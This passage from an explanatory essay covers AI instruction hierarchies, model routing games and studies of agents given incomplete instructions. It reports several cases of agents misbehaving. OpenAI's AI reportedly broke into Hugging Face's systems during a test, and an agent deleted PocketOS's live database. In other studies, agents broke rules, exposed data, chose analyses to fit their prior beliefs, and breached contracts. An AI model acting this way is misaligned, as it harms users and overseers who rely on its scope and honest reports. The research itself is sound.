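Obedience is also dangerous when the user means harm. OpenAI addresses this with root-level rules, but it has to write them before it knows what people will ask for. It therefore wants models to follow the spirit of a rule as well as its wording. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version of the spec, Mowshowitz questioned how well this would work under pressure. A user with a good enough story might persuade a model that the spirit of a rule allows what its wording forbids. Systems that aim at good outcomes can be misled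 in the same way.

It isn't always clear whose orders count. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to recommend the shop's own brand, and a customer asks for the best kettle. The shop is the developer, so its instruction takes priority, and the customer may not know that it exists. OpenAI expects companies that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors, but this is weak protection against a restriction she can't see. OpenAI adds that she can always use ChatGPT itself, where it promises to be open about the important rules. When two instructions have the same authority, the assistant follows the later one. This works well for one person who changes her mind, but less well for a couple who share an account and disagree.

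Mirsky objects to strict obedience because even a well-meaning user gives bad orders when the system knows more than she does. The warehouse robot shows the appeal and the risk of letting a system act on that knowledge. Suppose that leaving its fenced area prevents 100 in damage if there is a fire and causes 20 if there isn't. The robot should then leave whenever it thinks the chance of a fire is more than one in six. But anyone who can convince it that a fire is that likely can get it to leave. If a supervisor can answer quickly, the robot would do better to ask her first.

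Anthropic's constitution argues that if a model refuses to help with a weapon only because its developer told it to, it will have no reason to refuse if it stops accepting the developer's authority, whereas a model that cares about the victims still will. More careful orders wouldn't solve this problem. Defenders of obedience can answer that nobody can yet reliably check whether a model has good values, so people need to be able to correct it if it doesn't. Anthropic largely accepts this answer, which is why Claude may object to a shutdown but not resist it. In the October revision, OpenAI likewise tells its models to support human correction and shutdown, and to report any disagreement with a decision.

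Training may not produce the behaviour that either company describes. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully follow the Spec. It also connects the revision to the scrutiny that followed when OpenAI's own AI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The AI broke into the company's systems to pursue a goal that people had given it. A root-level rule in the revised Spec requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

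## A chatbot that picks the model unless the user does

OpenAI's chain of command determines which instructions a model must obey, but not which model receives them. AI companies usually offer several models, including *reasoning models*, which take longer and cost more to run because they work through a problem before answering. The user can choose a model or let a program called a *router* choose one.

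### From a router to a slider

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began routing easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 13 August that users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, with up to 3,000 messages a week for GPT-5 Thinking.

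In March 2026, OpenAI moved the automatic setting out of the main menu. *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Instant, Thinking and Pro as the main options, and puts "Auto-switch to Thinking" under a separate Configure button. OpenAI explained in its help page for GPT-5.5 that even when the user chose Instant, ChatGPT could still switch to Thinking for a complex task, and might not show that it had switched if the reasoning was brief.

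Android Authority reported that a later update gave paying users a slider that runs from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro. In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that Instant no longer switches to a higher level for complex requests from Plus and Pro subscribers. Typing "think harder" doesn't change the level either, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons. OpenAI had removed this passage by December.

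Some automatic choices remain. In the December version, OpenAI describes a setting for business customers that lets ChatGPT think for longer while Instant is selected. OpenAI moves users who select "Latest" to each new model, while those who select GPT-5.6 Sol by name stay on it. People on the free plan and the cheap Go plan get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and can ask it to think but can't switch to a better one.

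Programmers who build on language models have a similar choice about tools, such as a web search or a calculator. They can usually let the model decide whether to use a tool, require it to use one but let it pick which, or name the tool it must use. Even when the programmer names the tool, the model has some discretion because it writes the search query or the calculation.

### A game between user and provider

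A router saves the provider money when it picks a cheap model, but the user may have to try again if the answer is wrong. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, models this as a Stackelberg game between a provider with two models and a user with one task:

1. The provider chooses which model tries first. If that is the standard model, the provider also sets the probability s that a second attempt goes to the reasoning model, which Mahmood calls *cascading*.
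2. The user sees this policy and decides how likely she is to give up after a failed attempt.
3. The model tries the task. If it fails, she gives up or tries again, until she succeeds or leaves.

Each attempt with model i succeeds with probability pᵢ, takes tᵢ of the user's time and costs the provider cᵢ. Success is worth V to her. Her payoff is V times her chance of eventual success, minus the time she spends. The provider wants to minimise its computing costs plus a penalty P if she gives up. The penalty reflects the risk that she then cancels her subscription. The provider otherwise puts no weight on her payoff, whereas the assistant in the software-fault example weighed the user's payoff against its own effort.

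One attempt is worth Vpᵢ − tᵢ to the user. If this is positive, she does best to keep trying until an attempt succeeds, which takes 1/pᵢ attempts on average. Her average payoff is then V − tᵢ/pᵢ, and the provider pays cᵢ/pᵢ on average. If it is negative, she still can't refuse the first attempt, but she gives up if it fails.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the user's time includes checking the answer:

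| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| User's time per attempt | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Provider's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 8 cents |
| User's time per success | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Provider's cost per success | 5 cents | 10 cents |

If solving the task is worth 20 minutes to the user, she keeps trying with either model. The provider therefore gives her the standard model, which costs it 5 cents per success, rather than the reasoning model, which costs it 10. Her payoff is 20 − 10 = 10, but it would be 15 with the reasoning model. Mahmood calls this difference of 5 the *misalignment gap*. When both models are worth retrying, there is no gap if the same model is both cheaper and quicker per success.

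Now suppose the task is worth only 8 minutes. An attempt is then worth 8 × 0.2 − 2 = −0.4 with the standard model and 8 − 5 = 3 with the reasoning model. The user will make another attempt only if her chance s of getting the reasoning model is above about 0.12, the point at which 3s = 0.4(1 − s).

The provider has to decide whether keeping the user is worth the cost. If it never cascades, she leaves after one failure and the provider expects to pay 1 + 0.8P cents. If it cascades 12% of the time, she stays and it pays 6.6 cents. It therefore cascades only when P is above 7 cents. Her payoff is −0.4 either way, because the provider cascades only just often enough to stop her leaving.

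Mahmood's general rules depend on which models are worth retrying:

| Worth retrying | What the user does | Provider's cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Keeps trying | The model with the lower cost per success |
| Neither | Gives up after one failure | Standard if P is at most (c₂ − c₁)/(p₂ − p₁), otherwise reasoning |
| Only reasoning | Retries the standard model only if cascading is likely enough | Standard alone if P is low. If P is high, reasoning if that costs less per success, otherwise standard with just enough cascading |
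| Only standard | Retries if cascading is unlikely | Standard alone if its cost per success is below both P and the reasoning model's. Otherwise it depends on P and the costs |

For most values of P and the costs, the provider does best to pick one model and never cascade. The rules assume that the user knows the policy and the models' chances of success, but companies rarely publish this information. Mahmood suggests that users could act on estimates from past experience instead.

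### When slowing a model down pays

The provider may even want the user to give up. Suppose P is 3 cents and the task is worth 20 minutes to her. She costs the provider 5 cents if she keeps using the standard model until it succeeds, but only 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 cents if she leaves after one failure. The provider can make her leave by slowing the standard model from 2 minutes to just over 4, which gives another attempt a negative expected payoff. This saves the provider 1.6 cents and reduces her payoff from 10 minutes to slightly below zero.

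Mahmood proves that slowing the models never raises the provider's costs, and can lower them, when the penalty P is no higher than either model's cost per success. Slowing them works like a hidden price rise for a provider that can't raise its subscription price. A penalty as low as 3 cents is plausible. For a subscriber worth $10 in future profit, it means that one abandoned task makes her 0.3 percentage points more likely to cancel. Mahmood's argument is theoretical, and the paper gives no evidence that any company slows its models for this reason.

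The provider can also drive the user away by threatening to give her the reasoning model. Suppose that model takes 10 minutes per attempt and the task is worth 11 minutes, so only the standard model is worth retrying. If the provider announces at least a one-in-seven chance of cascading to the reasoning model, she gives up after the first failure and never gets it.

### If the user could name the model

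Mahmood suggests letting users choose their own model to protect against slowdowns. But the user in the paper can't choose a model and can only try again or give up. The derivation below uses Mahmood's payoffs but does not appear in the paper.

Suppose first that the user can name either model for every attempt, and that each model's speed stays the same. When both models are worth retrying, her average time per success under any policy lies between the two models' times per success, so no policy can do better for her than using only the model with the shorter time. If only one model is worth retrying, attempts with the other lower her payoff. If neither is, she wants whichever single attempt loses her less. She can therefore always close the gap by naming the right model. In the example, her payoff rises from 10 to 15 on the 20-minute task and from −0.4 to 3 on the 8-minute one. The provider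 now pays 10 cents for each.

This assumes that she knows how hard her task is, which a good router might judge better. Suppose both models always solve half of her 20-minute tasks at the first attempt, the other half are as in the table, and she can't tell which are which. Her average payoffs are:

| Who chooses | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Provider's router, which always uses the standard model | 14 |
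| User, who always names the reasoning model | 15.5 |
| User, who names the standard model first and the reasoning model after a failure | 16 |
| Router that knows which tasks are hard and wants what she wants | 16.5 |

The ideal router's information would save her only half a minute, because she learns that the task is hard from one failed attempt with the standard model. It would save her more if she couldn't easily recognise a wrong answer.

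A provider can limit the extra cost by capping how often the user can order the reasoning model. If she gets 50 reasoning messages a week, she can solve about 40 tasks with them, at a cost to the provider of at most $2 more than with the standard model. Naming the reasoning model gains her 5 minutes on any task worth more than 10 minutes and less on smaller ones, so she should save her orders for the bigger tasks. OpenAI, for example, gives subscribers to its $200 plan a weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, and ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium when they use it up.

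Charging for each attempt would remove the provider's reason to steer her. If she paid 1 cent for a standard attempt and 8 cents for a reasoning attempt, the reasoning model would cost her 5 cents more per success and save her 5 minutes. She would ask for it if her time were worth more than 60 cents an hour, and the provider would cover its costs either way. OpenAI's subscriptions instead charge for the right to choose. Plus includes Medium and High, but Extra High requires a more expensive plan.

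A provider could also slow down the model the user wants. If each reasoning attempt took just over 8 minutes instead of 4, the reasoning model would take longer per success than the standard model, so she would switch back. Her right to name a model would then not help her on these tasks. The provider would gain however high P was, because she wouldn't give up.

It could even leave her worse off than if she had never had that right. Suppose P is 20 cents, and half of her 20-minute tasks are hard enough that the standard model solves them only one time in twenty. The standard model costs 20 cents per success on those tasks, so the provider's router already uses the reasoning model for them, and her payoff is 15. Her payoff on the other tasks is 10, so she averages 12.5, and the provider has no reason to slow anything down.

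Once she can name the reasoning model, she will also use it for the other tasks, which doubles what they cost the provider. The provider then gains by slowing the reasoning model to just over 8 minutes. She goes back to the standard model for the other tasks and gets 10. She still needs the reasoning model for the harder tasks, but because it is now slower, she gets only about 10 on those too. Her average falls from 12.5 to about 10.

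The claim about extra orders doesn't apply here because it assumes that a new order doesn't change how well the existing methods work. If the provider could slow the reasoning model only when the user named it, she could leave the harder tasks to the router and lose nothing.

### Taking the task to a rival

A user who can switch to another company has more influence over her provider, even if she neither leaves nor gives an order. Suppose a rival would give her a payoff of 12 on the 20-minute task in the first example, where her provider gives her 10. To keep her, the provider can cascade one time in six, which cuts her average time per success from 10 minutes to 8 and raises the provider's cost from 5 cents to 7. (These figures are also derived.)

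Many business customers can switch providers easily, because platforms such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models in one place. Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, model customers who divide their requests among providers according to price, delay, congestion and how good they think each LLM is. When fitted to OpenRouter data, their model of customer behavior explains about 90% of the variation in traffic. On such a platform, a provider that slows its LLMs can expect to lose requests to its rivals. Guo and colleagues also note that a provider can raise its price and still gain customers if its service improves enough.

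Competition may also help when assistants give biased advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a user who consults several AI systems before she acts. Each provider first commits to how its system will answer, and everyone's payoff depends on what she does and on facts she can't see. Some weighted average of the providers' payoffs must match hers, up to a constant and an error of at most ε, but no individual provider's payoff has to.

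In the paper's main example, a doctor consults AI systems built by drug companies. Suppose three drugs are available, each made by a different company. Each company's payoff is the benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its drug. The companies' average payoff is the benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes. The biases cancel out, so ε is zero.

Suppose the doctor tests all three systems and then uses only the one that is best for her patients. If that system were worse than a perfectly aligned one, any company could get her to switch by offering an aligned system. The average company would gain, because the average payoff rises with the benefit to patients, so at least one company would do it. In equilibrium, her patients therefore do as well as they would with an aligned system. Collina and colleagues prove that when the biases don't cancel exactly, she loses at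 most 2ε.

The same bound holds if she consults every system, provided that a perfectly aligned one could have shown her the best action. A weaker version holds for a user who honestly reports her beliefs to each system and sometimes picks an inferior action. This version requires, roughly, that what she knows becomes less useful once she learns what the systems know. It also allows for errors in her estimates. With three possible actions and a 1% chance of failure, its worst-case formulas require about 900 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee that she estimates each action's value to within 0.1.

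None of this helps much if all the companies have the same bias. If every company gained 0.2 when the doctor chose the cheapest treatment, ε would be 0.1 and she could lose the full 0.2. Providers that route requests have this problem because they all save money when a user accepts a cheaper model. They also want to keep the user as a customer, whereas the drug companies in the doctor example care only about what the doctor prescribes.

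Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of AI systems can match a user better than any one of them. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, treating its answers to one prompt as the user's preferences and its answers to 100 rewordings of that prompt as the imperfect AI systems. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single system. When they repeated the test with films, using people's average ratings as the user's preferences, the error fell by up to 75%. A simple average of the systems did worse on films than the best single one, so the improvement there depended on the weights. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any one model.

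These results only partly support the assumption. The theorems require the error to be small for every action and every state of the world, but the experiments measured average squared error. The 100 systems in each of the first two tests were also the same kind of model with different prompts, and real companies' models may share biases that no mixture can remove.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games in which a user picks one of up to six AI systems. Her payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and in most cases it rose noticeably when a second system joined the first. But their user knows exactly how well each system would serve her before she picks one, and they say later work should drop this kind of assumption of perfect judgement.

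## Language-model agents with missing instructions

A request usually leaves something for the model to decide, whichever model receives it. The software example assumed that the assistant carries out every order and that its free choices serve a fixed objective. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions on *AI agents*, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The researchers vary how much the instruction specifies and observe what the agent does.

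Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and it deletes a colleague's file. If the user had told it to leave the colleague's files alone, it failed to obey. If she hadn't mentioned them, it may have failed to infer that she would mind. Or it may have known she would mind and deleted the file anyway to finish sooner, in which case it was pursuing another objective. The outcome is the same in each case, so a researcher can tell these explanations apart only by changing what the user says or what the agent gains by deleting the file.

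### Leaving out the goal or the rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 office and computing tasks. One version tells the agent everything it needs. The others leave the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules (such as which tools are off limits) unclear or missing. Huang and colleagues tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3), each in four *harnesses*, the programs that pass a model its instructions and run its tools. With three attempts at every version, this made 20,160 runs.

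They scored every run against the full task, including any part the agent hadn't seen. To complete a task, an agent had to produce the right result by the required steps. Nobody answered the agents' questions in the experiment, so the last column of the table is an estimate of what would have happened if someone had.

| What the instruction lacks | Completed the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Both, with answers (estimate) |
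|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| A clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Clear rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Key rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An unclear or missing goal lowers completion by 57.2 percentage points on average. Unclear or missing rules lower completion by an average of only 2.1 points, but they lower compliance with the rules by 73.0 points.

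Both large numbers look less damning given the actual requests. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. The version without a goal includes the file's location but not what to do with the file. Nobody could work out from this that the user wants a line count, and an agent that asks the user scores the same as one that gives up.

In another task, the agent has to find times for a meeting. The full version forbids opening protected profiles, and the description of the tool that opens them warns that they reveal account details. The version without rules omits the ban and the warning. It also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens a profile is then arguably following its instructions, but Huang and colleagues count this as a violation because the full task forbids it.

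The top row is therefore the best evidence about obedience, because the agents there knew the rules. They broke them in only 1.3% of runs. An agent can't disobey a rule it has never seen, but it may fail to infer the rule, or guess that the user would object and carry on anyway. These scores don't show which happened. Huang and colleagues also counted how often GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness exposed sensitive data on 33 of the tasks. It did so in none of the 99 runs with full instructions, in 56 runs with unclear rules and in 98 runs with missing rules.

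Agents also broke the rules in 6% to 8% of runs when the goal or the context was incomplete, although those versions of the instructions largely kept the bans. One possible reason is that agents open more things when they look for missing information. GLM-5.3 in Codex used forbidden tools in about 12% of runs when key context was missing, compared with 0.7% when it had full instructions.

The agents' free choices also varied between attempts. With full instructions, 85% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts, and 67% succeeded every time. With an unclear goal, 40% succeeded at least once, but only 11% succeeded every time. This doesn't undermine the claim about extra orders, because V(open) is an average and can stay the same while individual results vary. But when the goal is unclear, a user who has tried an agent once knows less about what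 it will do next time.

### Guessing what the user meant

In 2026, an agent working on a test system at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite this as an example of an agent finishing a plausible task in the wrong place. They built 69 tasks, such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a service, from documented incidents and the known behaviour of software tools.

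Each task has one right action, but Ji and colleagues worded the request in 32 ways. They varied how clearly it stated the action and how precisely it named the object. They also varied whether a mistake would stay contained or damage a shared live system, which changes the stakes without making the request vaguer. They gave the resulting 2,208 requests to five combinations of model and harness and let the agents act without anyone's approval.

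Vague references to the object did the most harm. The agents acted in about 71% of runs when the request named the object exactly, and still acted in about 60% when it said something like "the old one". In the runs where they acted, the share in which they did the right thing and nothing more fell from 68% to 9%, and the share in which they changed the wrong object rose from 10% to 75%. Unclear wording about the action did less harm, lowering the share of right actions from 51% to 29%.

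Agents changed the wrong object or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness, or 27% to 46% of all runs. They went too far most often on systems that many services share. The rate was 60% of runs on tasks involving control of deployment and traffic and 77% on tasks involving control of capacity and monitoring, but no more than 38% on any other kind of task.

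These agents could carry out an order, choose for themselves, or ask the user. Answering a question takes the user some time, so the agent has to weigh that time against the risk of a wrong guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she tells it to delete "the old branch" and it is 80% sure which of two branches she means. Deleting the right one is worth 10 to her, and the time she would spend answering a question is worth 5.

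If she can easily restore a branch, deleting the wrong one is a loss of 10 for her. A guess is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and a question is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent should guess. But if the other branch holds the only copy of a colleague's work, and deleting it is a loss of 200 for her, a guess is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −32, so the agent should ask, even though it is just as sure as before.

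The agents acted about as often when a mistake would damage a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked more often than any other combination of model and harness, in 47% of the shared-system cases and 42% of the contained ones. Ji and colleagues explain that a vague object gives the agent an obvious question, such as which branch the user means, while danger leaves no missing fact to ask about. That explains why danger alone prompts no question, but not why an agent that already doubts which branch the user means would guess just as readily when a mistake could destroy the only copy of a colleague's work. The experiment can't show whether the agents missed the stakes or gave them too little weight.

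In many cases where instructions are missing, an agent can make a mistake without disobeying. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong branch after being asked to delete "the old one" hasn't broken an order.

### What a question recovers

An agent asks only if it notices that something is missing. Huang and colleagues made the estimates in the table by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average under full instructions. This raises success by 24 points when the goal is missing but by only 7 when it is unclear, presumably because agents notice a missing goal more easily than an unclear one. When a rule is missing, success rises by only 3 points, because the request may look complete and the agent then has no reason to ask. The estimates assume that the user would supply everything the agent lacked, and they do not count any damage the agent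 did before asking.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete tasks. Agents could put questions to a simulated user, played by a language model that knew the missing information. The researchers tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which have newer successors, and counted a task as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

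On 100 tasks that involve choosing and using tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of them with full instructions but only 47% of the incomplete versions. When it could ask questions, it solved 78% of the incomplete versions. GPT-5.2 improved from 42% to 74% and asked in 97% of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 32 points but asked in 73%. On 100 programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%, compared with 96% when it had full instructions. Pu and colleagues chose many of the incomplete tasks because agents had failed them in trials, so the drops are probably larger than they would be for everyday requests.

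They then tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would ask fewer questions if its prompt described the user as busy. They repeated the tool tasks 300 times with each description of the user. Without questions, the model got an average of 39.3% of each task right.

| What the prompt says about the user | Questions asked | Average share right |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |
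| Nothing | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 64.9% |

Asking the busy user 124 questions added 16.7 points. Over 300 runs, that is about 50 tasks' worth of progress, or one task for every two or three questions. Going from 186 questions to 266 added 2.3 points, or roughly one task for every eleven or twelve questions. A user with little time may well prefer not to be asked those last 80 questions.

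However, the descriptions include instructions on when to ask as well as the burden of asking, and one includes an instruction not to guess. The results therefore show that Sonnet 4.5 follows instructions about asking, but they don't show that it would work out the burden of an interruption on its own.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the same OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 11% in the OpenCode harness. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 27% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. So a user who chooses a harness also partly chooses, probably without knowing it, how much her agent will decide without her.

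### The same data under another name

A user can state her question exactly and still leave the agent to decide how to answer it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tests whether an agent's choice of method depends on what it already believes. In the medical task, the agent gets 20,000 synthetic patient records and has to say whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Different versions call the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination, or just "Exposure X". The records are otherwise identical across versions, and Yang constructed them so that the exposure does cause cancer.

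Yang ran GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 50 times each with every label, for a total of 1,800 runs including similar tasks about election fraud and military invasions. Yang had first asked the agents which claims they thought more likely. All four considered alcohol the most likely cause of throat cancer and vaccination the least likely.

The right method adjusts for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. The agent can also adjust for how often patients saw a doctor and how many medicines they took after the exposure, but this hides part of the harm. If an exposure makes people ill, they will see doctors more often, so comparing only people with the same number of visits removes some of the exposure's effect.

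GLM-5.2 concluded that alcohol causes cancer in every run, but it reached the same conclusion about vaccination in only 12%, or 6 runs out of 50. Yang then repeated the task with more guidance:

| What the user settles | "Yes" for alcohol | "Yes" for vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 100% | 12% |
| Also that she wants the exposure's total effect | 100% | 28% |
| Also that the visits and medicines came after the exposure | 100% | 46% |

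With more guidance, GLM-5.2 gave the right answer about vaccination more often, though still less than half the time. The user describes her goal and the data more clearly but never tells the agent to leave out the later visits, so the remaining errors aren't disobedience. Missing information doesn't fully explain them either, because the original notes on the data already said that the visits and medicines came from the follow-up period. The last row mostly emphasizes something the agent could have read before.

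An analyst can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same numbers. Suppose the data are ten times as likely if the exposure is harmful as if it isn't. If she was 90% sure that alcohol causes throat cancer, she should now be 99% sure. If she had given vaccination a 1% chance of causing it, she should raise this to only about 9%. But she shouldn't choose her method based on the answer it gives.

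To check for this, Yang made a second dataset in which the exposure is harmless, but adjusting for the later visits and medicines can make it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent preferred an analysis that adjusted for them.

| Agent | Harmful: alcohol | Harmful: vaccination | Harmless: alcohol | Harmless: vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
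| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 included later visits in 72% of the vaccination runs when they hid the harm, and in none when they would have made a harmless vaccine look dangerous. An agent that thought later visits mattered only for vaccines would have included them in both sets of data. GLM-5.2 seems to have made the choices that supported its existing belief, although Yang calls the evidence for this only suggestive. GPT-5.6 Sol never included later visits, and its yes-or-no answers changed with the label only in the election task.

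In the software example, the user could look up the assistant's bias towards each method. GLM-5.2's bias towards including later visits depends on the topic and on which way the result is heading, and its final answer might not reveal either influence. The user could forbid GLM-5.2 to adjust for anything that happened after the exposure, much as she could forbid the stock fix. But she would need to understand the statistics to do that, and she may have delegated the analysis because she doesn't understand them.

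### Breaking an agreement

The agents in these experiments apparently had nothing to gain by ignoring the user's wishes. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, gave their agents a clear reason to break an agreement. Each agent plays a customer or a caterer under a contract that sets payments and deliveries over eleven weeks. The researchers ran 4,860 games using 180 ready-made contracts, with Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and several simple programs for comparison. They told the models only to maximise their own payoff.

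When the other party was a program that kept to the contract unless the model broke it first, the models broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, had the highest rate. It typically waited until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. Backward induction leads to the same move, since the caterer has no food left to withhold. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 366 on average this way, compared with 344 for a program that kept its side of the contract.

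The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. Sajja and colleagues also used a language model to help classify why each breach happened, based on the agents' written reasoning. In this preliminary count, 94% of the customers' breaches were deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers' were. A caterer can also fail because ingredients spoil or don't arrive.

The models had been instructed to maximise a payoff, and breaking their contract with the other party did that, so the breaches were not necessarily disobedience. Sajja and colleagues therefore repeated the games with added prompts that either told the models not to break the contract first or described incentives to keep it, such as dealing with the same partner again. The rate of breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

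The ban would have changed little if the models had been unable to keep the contracts or unwilling to follow instructions. Some of the remaining breaches may be accidents, since even the program designed to comply failed in 2.8% of its games as a caterer. But the comparison doesn't show why the models broke the contracts before the ban. They may have thought their user would want the extra money, or taken the instruction to maximise it literally.

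Honesty also lowered payoffs. When the prompts combined the ban with the incentives, the customers' payoffs fell towards those of the compliant program, and the caterers' fell well below them. A user who cares only about a single contract would therefore earn more by not giving the order, unless the other party finds out how her agent behaves.

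## Users who misjudge the assistant they delegate to

A user who leaves a choice open has to predict what the assistant will choose. In most cases so far, the user predicted correctly or at least knew how likely each possibility was. A real user may be wrong about what the assistant knows or wants, and may then rely on it too much or too little.

### Trusting an assistant with everything, or with one thing

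In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues ask when a user should delegate decisions to an assistant if she isn't sure how good it is. She has to weigh how accurate its beliefs are, how close its goals are to hers, and which problems it can take on that she can't.

The most demanding case is a user who would hand over any decision at all. Even if the assistant shares her goals, this makes sense only if she has *total trust* in its beliefs. Total trust requires that, for any quantity X, such as the profit from a sale, and any threshold t, if she learns only that the assistant expects X to be at least t, she then expects the same.

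One of their examples shows how easily this fails. A user thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Her assistant puts the chance at 60% when it is going to rain and at 40% when it isn't. She knows this, so she knows the assistant is far too cautious. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet.

She can safely let the assistant decide whether to buy. It always buys below 40 cents and never buys above 60, as she would. Between those prices it buys only when it is going to rain, so it does better than she could.

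In an invented variant, the ticket costs 90 cents, and the sale goes ahead only if the assistant has put the chance of rain at 60%. The user knows that it always rains in those cases, so she would buy the ticket and make 10 cents. The assistant refuses because it expects to lose 30 cents. It expects the seller to gain 30 cents, but she expects the seller to lose 10, so she doesn't totally trust the assistant.

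Someone who delegates every decision has to allow for decisions like this one, which depend on the point where she and the assistant disagree. Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this for assistants whose goals may differ from the user's. Delegating every decision makes sense only if the assistant shares every preference between two actions that she would have after learning what it believes and wants. If they disagreed about even one pair, she could face a choice between just those two actions, and she would do better to make that choice herself.

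Delegating a single problem requires much less. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. She would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so on her own she leaves it shut. Bob can find out one amount that isn't in the box. But he counts every gain or loss as its square root, so a $400 loss counts as −20 and a $225 gain as 15.

If Bob learns that the box doesn't contain −$400, he opens it, as Alice would want. If he rules out $25, he also opens it, because 10 + 15 is more than 20, although Alice would then lose $25 on average. Otherwise he leaves it shut. On average he earns her $22.92. A Bob who cared about money exactly as she does would earn her $29.17, so his different taste costs her about $6, much less than his information is worth. Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee and still recommend using him, but given the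 choices they list for him, Alice would then lose money on average.

Bias can also outweigh better information. Suppose the box contains −$5, $3 or $8, and Alice would earn $2 on average by always opening it. Bob again rules out one amount, but he values opening the box either $4 more or $3 less than she does, and she can't tell which. She would average only $1.92 if he decided, so she should decide for herself.

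An assistant may also be worth using because it has better options. If Alice can reach three boxes worth an average of $0.67 to her, and Bob can reach five worth an average of $1.90, she gains by using him even if he charges $1. For small decisions that come up often, she can try both choosing for herself and using Bob, and see which earns more, but this is a poor way to decide whether to trust an assistant when a mistake would be serious.

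### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

To judge an assistant's bias, a user needs a fairly accurate idea of what it would choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* reports an experiment on whether people have one. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine choices involving small sums of money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user. They could read the AI's instructions and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer.

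| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
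| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

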